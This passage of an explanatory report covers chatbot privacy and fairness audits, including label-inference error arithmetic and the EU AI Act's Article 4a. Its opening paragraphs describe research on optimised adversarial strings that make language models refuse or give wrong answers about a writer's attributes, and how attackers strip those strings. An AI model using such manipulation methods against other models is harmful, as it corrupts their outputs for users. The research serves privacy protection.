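The added string's effectiveness depends much more on the target model. A string that Yan and colleagues optimised on three Llama models also worked on two newer Llama models not used in the optimisation, cutting one's accuracy from 54% to zero. But finding a string requires the model's word probabilities, so the researchers couldn't optimise one for GPT-4o or Gemini. Qwen2.5 kept naming attributes even after starting to refuse, so they searched instead for strings that would push it towards wrong answers. This cut its accuracy from 58% to 10%. However,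 if an attribute has only two options, an attacker who realises that the answers are nearly always wrong can reverse them.

Attackers can also clean the text first. When GPT-4o removed anything that looked out of place, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from zero to 34%, compared with 57% without any defence.

Neither part is easy to apply to private chats. A chatbot company can strip an odd string from a message, and a string that causes refusals might make the chatbot refuse the user's request. Rewriting with GPT-4o means sending OpenAI the text the user wants to protect. Dash and colleagues avoided this by running the rewriting models on their own servers, but those models are too large for most phones. Both tools were also tested on short texts, and the topics of a thousand messages could still be combined even if each message had been rewritten.

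### Checking for unequal treatment without profiling everyone

A company that collects no demographic data can't easily tell whether its chatbot gives women worse advice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) explains that most institutions lack complete demographic labels, and that labels may be missing more often for some groups than for others. Without results for each group, an audit could also report a narrower gap when the system had become worse for everyone.

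*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) suggests that language models could infer missing demographic labels, but cautions that estimated demographics can amplify existing bias. Labelling errors can also make an audit understate a gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, Llama labelled 458 of the women as men and 80 of the men as women. Suppose a chatbot gives good advice to 80% of the men and 60% of the women, a gap of 20 points. An audit using Llama's labels would find that 73% of the people labelled as men and 63% of those labelled as women got good advice, a gap about half the real size.

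That calculation assumes that Llama's mistakes are unrelated to the quality of the advice. If the chatbot gives worse advice to anyone it takes for a woman, grouping people by the same guess would measure the effect of the guess, not how women as a whole fared.

A voluntary survey avoids both problems for the people who answer it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used self-reported age and gender from 1,252 people who donated their chats. In Nigeria, 28% of women's conversations about health received a high-risk rating, compared with 10% of men's, while there was no clear difference in the other three countries. An audit without gender labels would have missed the difference in Nigeria. That difference might reflect what women asked rather than how ChatGPT treated them. People who sell their chat histories to researchers are also unlikely to be typical users. A company running its own survey could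 invite a random sample, store the answers separately from the product and delete them after the audit.

Testing with invented users requires no personal data. Kempermann and colleagues had health and finance professionals write client profiles at three levels of vulnerability. An auditor can use such profiles in paired tests, which show cause more clearly than a survey. But invented users are simpler than real ones, so an audit that relied only on them would probably underestimate the errors. In *Re-Centering Humans*, the share of extracted attributes that annotators found problematic was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones.

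EU law now favours these alternatives for the most sensitive traits. Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They are separate from the proposed GDPR changes, which are not yet law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new Article 4a lets companies process special category data to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Age and gender are not special category data, so using them in an audit still depends on the ordinary GDPR grounds. An auditor who wanted to infer users' pregnancies or sexual orientation from their chats would probably have to show first that testing with invented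 users would be inadequate.
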